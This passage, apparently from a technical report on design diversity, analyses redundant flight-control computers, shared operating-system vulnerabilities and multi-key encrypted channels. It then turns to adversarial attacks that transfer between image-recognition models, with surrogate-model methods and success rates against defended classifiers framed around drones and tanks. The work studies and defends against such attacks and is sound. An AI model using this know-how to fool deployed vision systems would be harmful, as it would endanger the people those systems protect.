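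Programs can share a weakness even when their test results differ. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which was to determine whether matching values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Each failed on whichever tests exposed its own variant of this shortcut. An attacker who recognised the shortcut could design a grid to defeat most of the 34 at once.

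## Dissimilar flight computers in airliners

Airliners have carried deliberately different flight-control programs since the early 1980s. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, and the computers move the surfaces on the wings and tail. A design fault in the computers could bring down an aircraft even if every part was working. Airbus and Boeing made different choices about which parts of the system to build in more than one way to guard against this.

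Concorde's electrical controls were analogue. The Airbus A310 was one of the first airliners with digital ones, though only for the slats, flaps and spoilers, which change a wing's lift and drag. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris note in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that one of these surfaces could cause a catastrophe by moving on its own, whereas losing the use of it would only add to the crew's work. Two programs suit this task because the system can stop the surfaces whenever the programs disagree, without working out which one is right.

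The A320, which entered service in 1988, could not simply shut down all its flight computers after a fault, because they operate all the control surfaces in normal flight and some of them must always keep working. Airworthiness rules also require any catastrophic combination of failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a probability of less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

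### Command and monitor

Each A320 flight-control computer is two computers in one box. The command channel calculates where a control surface should go. The monitoring channel, which has its own processor, memory, power supply and software, checks the result. If the two channels differ by more than a set amount, the one that detects the difference opens relays that disconnect the whole box. Another computer, already running on standby, takes over almost at once.

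The comparison needs a tolerance because two correct programs rarely agree to the last decimal place. A tolerance is easy to set for the angle of an elevator and much harder to set for a judgement about what a camera sees. The slides in Traverse (2026), *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, include a possible AI co-pilot and mention voting only with a question mark.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a way to compare a self-checking pair with a majority vote of three. Let p be the probability that a program contains no faults, and assume pessimistically that any two faulty programs fail in the same way. The vote is safe if at least two of the three programs are fault-free, which has probability p²(3 − 2p). The pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, the probability of being unsafe is 2.8% for the vote and 1% for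 the pair. The pair needs one program fewer, but it shuts down whenever either program is wrong, so it is only useful if something else can take over. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that each team's chance of writing a faulty program is independent of the other teams'.

On the A320, the computer that takes over may be of another type. The aircraft has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Each type has one program for command and another for monitoring, for a total of four, according to slides by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004), also called *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. According to a university note, *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, the two types use chips from different manufacturers, and different teams wrote the software for each channel in different languages.

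Airbus also made the SEC simpler by leaving out some of the ELAC's more elaborate functions, such as automatic protections against dangerous manoeuvres, so there are fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed. The two types have different functional specifications, so a mistake in one need not recur in the other. This is more diversity than in the launch-interceptor experiment, where every programmer worked from the same specification. The A320 also has a mechanical backup that lets the crew keep the aircraft flying while they restore the computers, although Airbus did not rely on it when certifying the design.

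On the larger A340-600, the first primary computer normally controls pitch. If it fails, control passes to a second primary computer and then to two simpler secondary ones. Any one of the four can fly the aircraft, and three would meet the safety target. The fourth allows an airline to let the aircraft depart with one computer broken.

Keeping the hardware different has become harder as the number of component suppliers has shrunk. Traverse and colleagues found that two design teams choosing parts independently were increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore had the teams agree on which parts each would use, which produced more diversity than keeping the teams apart.

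The Airbus fly-by-wire fleet had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006, and Traverse and colleagues describe two occasions when having two types of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both ELACs stopped because a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range in its specification. On an A340, an odd failure in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Traverse and colleagues consider the dissimilarity "fully justified", and these cases support them. But both faults were in hardware, so neither case shows that the separately written programs would have failed separately.

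### Boeing's single program

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has triple computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths (Yeh, 1998, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*). Each of its three primary flight computers contains three different processors. However, Ken Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer writing from memory in an online discussion, described the software as the same source code put through three compilers, which translate a program into a processor's instructions.

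Boeing had considered separate software teams and dropped the idea. Yeh pointed to university experiments in which isolated teams still made similar errors. Boeing had also found that the most common source of error was a basic requirement that was wrong or misunderstood. It wanted its developers to communicate freely so they could catch such errors, and rules separating the teams would have prevented this.

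A reactor-protection experiment described by Bishop supports the concern about requirements. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the faults from the specification, which accounted for 10 of the 18 that remained.

Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, nevertheless thinks Boeing assumed too readily that diversity requires complete separation. If one team spots an ambiguity in the specification, sending the correction to both teams may also pass on the first team's blind spots, but withholding it would leave the second team with a known error. His probability models show that removing some shared influences can help even when others remain. For example, if two versions come from equivalent processes, testing each with its own randomly chosen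 set of cases instead of one shared set can only reduce the expected rate of joint failure. Boeing could perhaps have let its teams talk and still benefited somewhat from having more than one.

The diversity that Boeing did use protects against a narrower set of faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* that different processors and compilers protect against defects in chips and tools but not against a wrong requirement or algorithm. Diversity in the high-level design tends to help with both kinds of fault, since different designs usually lead to different code, but it may cost more and be harder to apply correctly.

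A 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia on 1 August 2005 suffered a significant upset. Johnson and Holloway cite the Australian investigators' finding that a software anomaly had let data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty reach the primary flight computers and the autopilot. Using different processors cannot prevent this kind of failure, because processors that receive the same false data can all calculate the same wrong command.

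### Two frozen sensors

Airbus's computers also share sensors. The A321, a longer version of the A320, has three vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a threshold. The German accident investigation bureau's *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) describes how this protection put a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board into a dive.

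The aircraft left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes after take-off, at roughly 19,500 feet and −35°C, two of the three vanes froze within about a minute of each other, at close to 4.5 degrees. This was harmless at first, but the threshold falls as an aircraft speeds up, and it was down to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and lowered the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick back up to three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at 27,000 feet.

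The ELACs compared each vane's reading with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed by more than a set amount. If two vanes stick at the same wrong angle, the working vane is always twice as far from the mean as they are, so it is the first to be rejected. For example, if the true angle is 1.5 degrees and two vanes are stuck at 4.5, the mean is 3.5, which is 1 degree from the stuck vanes and 2 degrees from the working one. Using the middle reading instead of the mean would not have helped, because the middle reading would also be 4.5.

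The ELACs rejected the sound vane about a minute after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, when the dive was already under way. The vane had made no difference before then either, because the ELACs used only the first two readings to fly the aircraft as long as those passed the check, and used the third only for the comparison.

For nearly an hour the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no procedure for this in their handbook. A fault message pointed to the third vane. After exchanging messages with technicians on the ground, the crew switched off that vane's data unit, which was the only one with a correct reading. Nothing changed, so they switched it on again. The technicians then suspected from the transmitted values that the first two vanes had frozen. When the crew switched off the second unit, the flight controls went into a mode without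 the stall protection, and the autopilot worked again.

All three vanes were the same model from the same manufacturer. Traverse and colleagues describe an Airbus check that uses a different kind of measurement. When only one air-data unit is left, the computers compare it with independent sources such as an accelerometer. Over Spain the computers still treated two units as valid, so they did not use this check.

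The same thing had happened to an A320 near Perpignan in 2008. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered the sensors during a rinse three days before the flight, then froze and jammed the first two vanes. The aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board. The aviation-safety summary *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* lists a manufacturer's design fault as a contributing factor in the 2014 incident. As an interim measure, Airbus told crews in December 2014 to respond to such a dive by switching off two of the three air-data units, which disabled most of the redundancy. The European regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day.

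### The cost of more programs

Airbus and Boeing do not seem to have published how much a second or third program adds to the cost of development. Some costs arise only once, however many programs are written. Airbus tests its flight controls on a ground rig with real equipment, in a simulator and on up to four instrumented aircraft, and would need these facilities even for a single program. If a share s of the cost of one program arises only once, N programs cost s + N(1 − s) times as much as one. If s were one half, for illustration, two programs would cost 1.5 times as much as one, and three would cost twice as much.

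That formula leaves out the work of managing several teams. Strigini mentions extra coordination and the need for staff with particular skills. The burden can vary. Bishop reports that each team in one NASA experiment sent the coordinator an average of 150 questions about the specification, compared with 11 in a later experiment elsewhere.

Having several versions can make testing less work. Engineers feed the same inputs to all of them and investigate any disagreement, so they don't have to work out the right answer for every test in advance. Researchers who tested three reactor-protection programs this way found 31 of 33 known faults. With the launch-interceptor programs, the method found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods. The reactor team perhaps did better because it examined all three programs after every disagreement. In the launch-interceptor tests, a fault counted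 as found only if the majority was right, so a mistake shared by two programs could be missed when they outvoted a correct one. This kind of testing also won't reveal a mistake that produces the same wrong answer in every version.

Diversity could also save money if regulators accepted a less demanding development process in return. Traverse and colleagues explain that the aviation rules leave some room for this, but Airbus paid for both the most demanding process and dissimilar computers.

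Extra versions may add the most work when the software has to change. If three programs perform the same function, a change to that function has to be coded, reviewed and tested three times. Airbus has reduced this work by generating much of the code automatically from a formal specification. It uses different code generators for its two types of computer, since a fault in a shared generator could introduce the same error into both.

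A manufacturer could instead spend the money on testing one program more thoroughly. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, show that experiments help little with this choice. In the launch-interceptor data, both programs in a pair failed together about 64 times less often than a single program failed, but 30 times more often than independence would predict. Suppose a better process made each program 100 times more reliable. A pair would then fail about once in ten million uses if the first ratio still held, or about once in a billion if the second did. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that favours either ratio.

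### Accidents and attacks

Even 40 million flight hours are too few to confirm a target of one catastrophe per billion hours. If no catastrophic flight-control failure had occurred in those hours, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 7.5 per 100 million hours (3 divided by 40 million), which is 75 times the target. Comparison with the 777 does not help much, because it differs from an Airbus in far more than the number of its programs. The record does show that dissimilar computers can keep an aircraft flying through a hardware fault that disables every computer of one type.

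Airliners are a less useful example for deliberate attack, partly because the diversity is within each aircraft and not between aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising near Tampa pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says this probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that Airbus traced the problem to a recent ELAC software release vulnerable to cosmic radiation, though American investigators had not finished their inquiry. Airbus (2025) asked airlines to take immediate precautions. The recall covered some 6,000 jets, more than half of the A320 fleet, according to industry sources in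 Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025).

Radiation strikes aircraft at random, so thousands of jets with the same weakness did not all pitch down on the same day. They might if an enemy could trigger the weakness at will. The backup computers might save each jet, but the enemy would probably look for something the backups share, such as their sensors.

Traverse and colleagues say that protections against accidental faults are also valuable against malicious ones, alongside ordinary security measures. They report no test of this, and the frozen vanes suggest a limit. Rejecting the sensor that disagrees with the other two is normally sensible, because accidents seldom make two of three sensors wrong by the same amount at the same time. An attacker who could falsify two sensors would make them agree, and the computers would then discard the true reading.

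## Diverse software under attack: operating systems and a three-channel controller

Two versions of a program fail together by accident only when an input that defeats both happens to arrive. Suppose they share a failure on one input in a billion and receive ten inputs a second. In ordinary use, they would fail together about once every three years. An enemy who knows the input can supply it on the first day and repeat it as often as necessary, so the one-in-a-billion rate barely affects the danger. The danger depends on whether any input defeats both versions and how much work an enemy has to do to find one.

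Diversity can help in two ways. It may remove the shared failure, so that the enemy needs a separate exploit for each version and has to use them together. Or a shared failure may remain but be harder to find, because most exploits that work on one version fail on the other.

### Probability and a deliberate enemy

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks, although some security specialists disagree because attackers act on purpose and know what they are doing. The paper compares this dispute to an earlier one among engineers about software. People had called software failures "systematic" and concluded that probability did not apply to them, because a faulty program fails every time it receives the same input in the same internal state. But nobody knew when such an input would arrive, so users still experienced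 the failures as unpredictable. Attacks are uncertain in a similar way, because the attacker is unsure what is inside the system, and the defender is unsure what the attacker will try and when it will work.

The useful measure is therefore the time or effort an attacker needs to succeed for the first time. After that the pattern changes, because intruders may exploit a newly found vulnerability intensively until someone fixes it.

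Littlewood and Strigini accept that the numbers are hard to get. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but past statistics are almost useless for predicting a single attack by a hostile government, where a probability can only express the strength of someone's belief. That is a serious limitation for armed forces, whose main concern is hostile governments. Analysts can still use a model to show that one design beats another over a wide range of assumptions, and others can criticise those assumptions because the model makes them explicit.

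### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three grades of diversity by how much the designer knows. With separation, the designer keeps the versions away from common causes of failure, for example by isolating the teams or giving each computer its own power supply. At best, the versions then fail independently. Forced diversity also requires different methods. With tailored diversity, the designer knows where each version is weak and combines it with versions that are strong there. For instance, a designer might pair two pieces of hardware that are most reliable at different temperatures. In the security proposals that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, designers hoped that the same attack would not defeat different products, but none chose products to cover one another's known weaknesses.

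The right grade depends on the attack. The Internet relies on 13 root name servers, which help computers find the address for a name. The servers are in different parts of the world, so a fire at one leaves the others running, and attacking all the buildings would take an enemy nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. Guessing a separate password for each server would also take 13 times the work. However, a defect in software that all of them run would let the enemy into all 13 with little more effort than breaking into one. If false data planted in one server can corrupt the rest, the extra servers only give the enemy more places to start.

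Tailoring is most valuable when the enemy can choose the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini show this with intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. They use the covariance formula for two methods, where θ is now the chance that a detector misses a particular attack. Nobody can know θ for every possible attack, but a tester can estimate it for each type. If two detectors miss attacks of one type independently, the chance that both miss such an attack is the product of their miss rates for that type.

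The table gives an invented example with two types of attack. Detector A misses 10% of the first type and 50% of the second. It can be paired with a detector that has the same weaknesses or with one that has the opposite weaknesses, missing 50% of the first type and 10% of the second.

| | Type 1 missed | Type 2 missed | Average, if both types are equally common | If the enemy picks the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
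| Detector A alone | 10% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| A with a similar partner | 1% | 25% | 13% | 25% |
| A with an opposite partner | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each partner alone would miss 30% of attacks on average, so a buyer who saw only averages could not tell which to choose. Littlewood and Strigini found that most published tests of detectors reported only averages. They wanted results for each type of attack, partly because attackers decide how common each type is. With the opposite partner, neither of these two types is a good choice for the enemy, but that partner would not help against a third type that both detectors miss and no tester has thought of.

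### Security holes in eleven operating systems

Operating systems provide some of the best evidence in favour of diversity. Different organisations have developed them over decades, attackers have studied them closely, and there is a public record of their security holes. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues used this record in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011) to find out how often one hole affects several systems, and extended the work in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013).

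They had in mind groups of servers that follow the 3f + 1 rule, where four servers can tolerate one that an enemy controls. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) notes that such schemes assume the servers have no vulnerabilities in common. If that holds, an attacker needs two unknown vulnerabilities to take over two servers, and the owner may find and fix the first while the attacker is still looking for the second.

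The data came from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and covered eleven server systems from four families: BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows. For the years 1994 to 2011, Garcia and colleagues selected 2,563 holes and discarded those with vague, disputed or duplicate records, which left 2,270. They assumed that one exploit would work on every system listed for a hole. This is pessimistic, since an attacker may have to write a different exploit for each. (For AI models, the transfer rate measures how often one attack works on several.)

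They also read the description of every vulnerability to see which part of the system it affected, which let them compare a full installation with a stripped-down server that has no optional applications, is kept in a locked room and accepts no remote logins. For the stripped-down server, they counted only vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach over the network.

| Pair of systems | Holes in each, full installation | Shared, full installation | Shared, stripped down |
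|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

Common ancestry explains most of the pattern. Windows 2008 inherited much of its code from Windows 2003, and 84% of its recorded vulnerabilities were also in the older system. OpenBSD shared only about 1% of its vulnerabilities with Windows 2003. A buyer relying on diversity for protection should therefore look for a different family, not just a different product name.

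Stripping the servers down reduced the number of shared vulnerabilities by 56% on average in the 2011 study. In the later data, it doubled the number of operating-system pairs with no shared vulnerabilities, from 9 to 18 of the 55. It is a sensible precaution even without diversity, since it cut the vulnerabilities in Windows 2003 from 560 to 138.

On stripped-down servers, 130 holes affected two systems, 43 affected three, and only seven affected four or more. Three of those seven let a remote attacker run commands with high privileges. Another three were in the handling of TCP, the protocol that most Internet traffic uses, and could only make a server unavailable. One of these TCP holes was the most widespread of all, affecting three systems from the BSD family and three versions of Windows. The 2011 study attributes it to the design of TCP. Programmers who correctly implement a flawed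 protocol will all reproduce the flaw, as Boeing feared its separate teams would with a wrong requirement.

Garcia and colleagues then checked whether a buyer could have chosen a good combination in advance. Based on records up to 2005, Debian was the safest single system for stripped-down servers. Four Debian servers would have shared nine holes between 2006 and September 2010. The most diverse group based on the same records, Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD, had one shared hole in that period, which affected two of the four. In the second study, they chose a group using records from 2000 to 2009, and its stripped-down servers shared no holes in 2010 and 2011.

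These results are encouraging, especially because the buyer needs only public information and can use existing products. But a scheme that tolerates one compromised server can still be defeated if an enemy finds a single vulnerability shared by two of the four servers before the owner does.

### Gaps in the public record

The database does not record break-ins or include working exploits, so it doesn't show which of the vulnerabilities it lists an attacker could actually use. When an entry names several systems, it is often unclear whether anyone tested them all. Garcia and colleagues counted the same TCP vulnerability in nine systems in 2011 and in six in 2013. Researchers also examine popular software more closely, so two little-used systems may seem to share no vulnerabilities because few people have looked. The vulnerabilities that matter most in a war may be known only to an enemy's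 intelligence service and therefore missing from any public record.

Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, examined over 2,500 vulnerabilities in six server operating systems from late 2011 to late 2017. They found that the database lists the Linux kernel, the core that all Linux systems use, as a separate product. Kernel vulnerabilities made up about 40% of the total for the three Linux systems they studied. Garcia and colleagues had warned that their own counts would miss any vulnerability filed under the name of a component. They were surprised at how few vulnerabilities the Linux systems shared, and suggested that each distributor had customised its kernel. Missing kernel entries may be part of the reason. If so, Debian and Red Hat probably shared more than 66 vulnerabilities.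 The low counts of vulnerabilities shared by Linux and Windows should be more reliable, since Windows does not use the Linux kernel.

Garcia and colleagues proposed mixing old and new releases of the same system as a cheaper kind of diversity. They compared 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat and found that 85% of the 136 possible pairs had no recorded vulnerability in common. There is some doubt about this approach too, because the database sometimes leaves out obsolete releases that are vulnerable, and Gorbenko and colleagues report that most vulnerabilities newly discovered in older versions are also present in the latest ones.

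Gorbenko and colleagues add that counts of shared vulnerabilities leave out how long vendors take to patch them. If two different servers are both waiting for patches, an attacker can exploit a separate vulnerability in each and does not need a shared one. An owner of four different systems has to keep up with patches from four vendors and may fall behind on one of them.

### Different keys on three channels

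If the versions share no vulnerability, an enemy has to defeat them one by one. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) worked out how much extra effort this takes for an electric motor and its controller. Three sensors measure the motor's position and send encrypted readings to the controller over three separate wires. Commands travel back the same way, and a two-out-of-three vote at each end discards any message that differs from the other two.

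The wires may be several metres long, and an enemy who briefly reaches them can record some messages. The encryption keys are built into the hardware and never change, so the enemy can spend five or ten years looking for them and then return to inject false messages. The enemy can read the data on a channel with one key, but needs two keys to forge a command or a sensor reading because of the vote.

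No one can find a well-chosen modern key by trial and error, so Gashi and colleagues assume that some weakness has narrowed the search to T possible keys, all equally likely. An enemy who tries t of them has a chance τ = t/T of finding the right one. If all three channels use the same key, τ is both the chance that the enemy can read messages and the chance that they can forge them.

If the keys are different, the enemy does best to concentrate on one channel until its key turns up and then begin on another. Each wrong key that the enemy rules out makes the next guess on that channel more likely to be right, so switching early wastes work. The chance of finding one key is still τ, which means that different keys do not make the messages easier to read. To forge messages, the enemy must find a second key with whatever effort remains. The first key is equally likely to turn up at any point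 x in the search, which leaves τ − x for the second. Adding up the possibilities from x = 0 to x = τ gives

chance of finding two keys = τ²/2, for τ up to 1.

An enemy who can try a fifth of the possible keys has a 20% chance of forging messages if the channels share a key, but only a 2% chance if each has its own key. The next table shows the effort needed for a given chance of success, as a percentage of the work of trying every key on one channel.

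| Chance of forging messages | Effort with one shared key | Effort with different keys | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 20% | 10 times |
| 20% | 20% | 63% | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 2 times |
| 100% | 100% | 200% | 2 times |

Different keys are most useful against an enemy who would accept a small chance of success, as many might if the target were valuable enough. They greatly strengthen encryption that is already fairly strong, but add little if the enemy can try most of the keys.

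Diversity protects better against attack here than it would against accidents. If three channels each failed independently 20% of the time, the vote would fail 10.4% of the time. The enemy's success rate is lower, at 2%, because effort spent on one channel is not available for the others, whereas accidental faults can occur in all three at once.

The result depends on the keys being unrelated, so that finding one doesn't help an attacker find the next. A designer can ensure this by drawing the keys at random, but there is no way to do the same with two programs or two trained models, so the squared term in the formula is probably too optimistic for them.

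### A supplier's hidden flaw

Different keys do not help if the encryption product has a flaw that lets the enemy easily obtain any key. Someone at the supplier might have planted the flaw, or the enemy might have bought knowledge of an accidental one. The designer can use different products in the three channels to counter this. Gashi and colleagues assume that several equally good products are on the market, that some have such a flaw, and that the designer cannot tell which. If one product out of five is flawed, the chances are as follows.

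| Products in the three channels | Enemy can read messages | Enemy can forge messages |
|---|---|---|
| One, used in all three | 20% | 20% |
| Two, one of them used twice | 40% | 20% |
| Three | 60% | 0% |

Using a different product in each of the three channels rules out forgery, because at most one channel can be flawed. But it triples the chance of a leak, because an enemy who can read any one channel learns what all three carry. Using two products is the worst choice because it doubles the chance of a leak and leaves the chance of forgery unchanged, since the flawed product may be the one in two channels. A defence ministry could make the same mistake by adding a second AI supplier.

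If two of the five products are flawed, using three instead of one reduces the chance of forgery only from 40% to 30% and raises the chance of a leak from 40% to 90%. If three are flawed, the chance of forgery also rises, from 60% to 70%.

Whether three products are worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse a forged command would be than a leak. If one product in five is flawed, a forged command must do more than twice as much harm as a leak, and if two in five are flawed, more than five times as much. Gashi and colleagues expect forgery to be harmful enough for most controllers that a sophisticated enemy would want to sabotage, because a forged command can cause an accident. The answer is less obvious for a military system whose data would help an enemy find its users. The two kinds of harm also overlap somewhat, because leaked data may help the enemy prepare a later attack.

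The calculation assumes that flaws occur in products at random. An enemy who plants flaws would try to find out which three products the designer had bought and then corrupt two of them. The products must also be different throughout. Gashi and colleagues mention separate methods of generating keys, and even separate couriers and warehouses, in case someone intercepts the chips on the way to the factory and studies them.

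### More places to attack

Every component added for protection also gives an enemy something else to attack, and the operating-system data show how large this effect can be. Garcia and colleagues used the 2000–2009 records to choose a group of NetBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. In the next two years its stripped-down servers had no holes in common but 46 in total, 36 of them in Windows 2003. Four Debian servers would have had two holes, each present on all four machines. An enemy who had to control two servers would have preferred the Debian group, but one who only wanted to copy data that every server held would have had 46 ways in to the mixed group. Littlewood and Strigini mention a partial remedy called secret sharing, which splits data among servers so that a break-in at one reveals little or nothing.

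An extra channel can also make a system easier to shut down. Gashi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls one half of a self-checking pair, the arrangement used in Airbus flight computers, can shut the pair down by making the halves disagree. To issue a false command, the attacker would need to control both halves.

Attackers can also target the equipment that manages the versions. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) describes a group of servers that uses intrusion alerts to decide when to restore a server that an attacker may have taken over. The system recovers faster than earlier designs, but an attacker can flood it with false alerts, triggering unnecessary recoveries.

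A diverse system also costs more to run. Garcia and colleagues list the price of the products, the software that keeps the servers consistent, more complicated management and recovery, and problems with applications that depend on one supplier's features. They think an owner can estimate these costs fairly easily, but that the gain in security is hard to predict. They still consider diversity a reasonable and relatively cheap precaution for owners who would lose a great deal from a break-in and whose applications already run on several operating systems.

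## Attacks that carry over between image-recognition models

Separately built image-recognition models often share weaknesses. An enemy who has never seen the model inside a drone can download or train another model that does a similar job, look for alterations that fool it, and use the same alterations against the drone. Researchers call the practice model a surrogate and say that an attack transfers if it also works on the real target.

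The attacker can see every parameter of a surrogate model and calculate how changing each pixel would affect its output. Testing attacks on the surrogate also sends nothing to the real target, so the defender gets no warning.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misread an image, and that the altered images often fooled other networks too. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow used this transfer to attack models whose inner workings they could not see, and Yanpei Liu and colleagues began preparing attacks on several surrogates, or stand-in models, at once. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published adversarial training, still the leading defence, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it. Researchers call such models robustly trained. Work on transfer has grown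 quickly since then, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than a hundred methods in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

### Fragile features

The simplest explanation for transfer is shared training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *DVERGE* that attacks transfer widely between networks trained on the same images. These networks can learn only what the images contain, so they tend to learn the same features.

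Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn some features that are useful but fragile. Suppose one camera took most of the tank photographs in a training set and left a faint grain on them. The grain would help a network identify tanks, although no person would look for it, and an attacker could add or remove it with tiny changes to an image. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar fragile features. An attack that imitates one of these features will fool all the networks that rely on it.

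A third explanation is geometrical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A model's decision boundary is the surface in this space where its answer changes. If two models have boundaries in similar places, a change that moves an image across one will often move it across the other. Yang and colleagues plotted the boundaries around a test image for three small networks with ordinary training, and all three were vulnerable in the same direction.

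These explanations probably describe one process, since shared data leads to shared features and shared features lead to similar boundaries. They point to different remedies, however. A buyer could look for models trained on different data, or a developer could train models to rely on different features. A new architecture helps only if it moves the boundaries. (Programs that play board games can share weaknesses too, though in their play and not in perception.)

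### One surrogate and twelve targets

Wang and colleagues tested the methods in their catalogue under the same conditions. For most of the tests, they altered images to fool ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which processes an image by combining information from small neighbouring patches. They then tried the altered images on twelve other models. Three were convolutional networks and four were transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of an image. The other five had some kind of defence.

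The test used 1,000 photographs. An attack could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, or about 6% of the full range. Researchers call this limit the attack's budget. An attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer.

| Model under attack | Basic attack | Refined attack from 2017 | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three other convolutional networks | 18–37% | 37–58% | 99% |
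| Four transformers | 8–16% | 15–28% | 91–97% |
| A robustly trained model | 40% | 41% | 61% |
| A model behind an image-cleaning filter | 9% | 13% | 89% |

Adding a transformer to a convolutional network gave little protection against the strongest attack, which transferred at least 91% of the time. The basic attack transferred at most 16% of the time, so a buyer who saw only that result might have thought the protection was good. Most of that apparent protection came from the weakness of the attack. Wang and colleagues explain that the basic method overfits the surrogate, exploiting peculiarities that other networks lack. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two models have different vulnerabilities unless the tester used a strong attack.

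These rates are for single models, but they are high enough to set a minimum failure rate for voting. The strongest attack fooled the transformers ViT, PiT and Swin on 90.6%, 95.3% and 96.3% of the images, so they were correct on 9.4%, 4.7% and 3.7%, a total of 17.8%. A majority needs two correct answers on the same image, so two-out-of-three voting could have been right on at most half that total, or 8.9% of the images. It would have failed on at least 91%, however the errors overlapped.

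The robustly trained model did best against this attack, and the table may understate how well it did. Its error rate was about 40% even against the weakest attacks, probably because it misclassifies nearly that many unaltered photographs. If so, the strongest attack caused errors on only about a third of the images the model would otherwise have classified correctly. Another attack, though weaker on average, raised its error rate to 71%.

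Attackers can also use diversity. When Wang and colleagues prepared the 2017 attack on four convolutional networks at once, its average success against the four transformers rose from 23% to 54%. In the other direction, the best attack prepared on a transformer fooled the convolutional networks 77% to 91% of the time. An extra model costs a defender more than an attacker, because the defender has to buy, test and maintain it, while the attacker can prepare attacks on another public model for almost nothing.

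### Choosing the wrong answer

Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer, transfer less well than untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong answer. An enemy who wants to hide a tank may need only an untargeted attack, because it may not matter whether the model calls the tank a lorry or a barn. Making a bus look like a tank requires a targeted attack. The strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark fooled the seven undefended models 91% to 99% of the time. When Wang and colleagues required it to produce a particular wrong answer, it succeeded only 13% to 34% of the time, even with 300 rounds of adjustment instead of 10.

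Other methods did better at this. The two leading methods had success rates of 23–73% and 42–94% on the same seven models, though Wang and colleagues' text and figures are inconsistent about which was best. Both succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the robustly trained model. Robust training is still not a reliable protection against faked targets, because the attack that succeeded only 13% to 34% of the time elsewhere succeeded 45% of the time against this model.

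When models choose among many possible answers, an untargeted attack may make two of them wrong in different ways, and their disagreement can alert an operator. If the only possible answers are yes and no, as in the launch decision in the interceptor experiment, two wrong models will agree, so the operator gets no warning.

### Medical scans and changed weather

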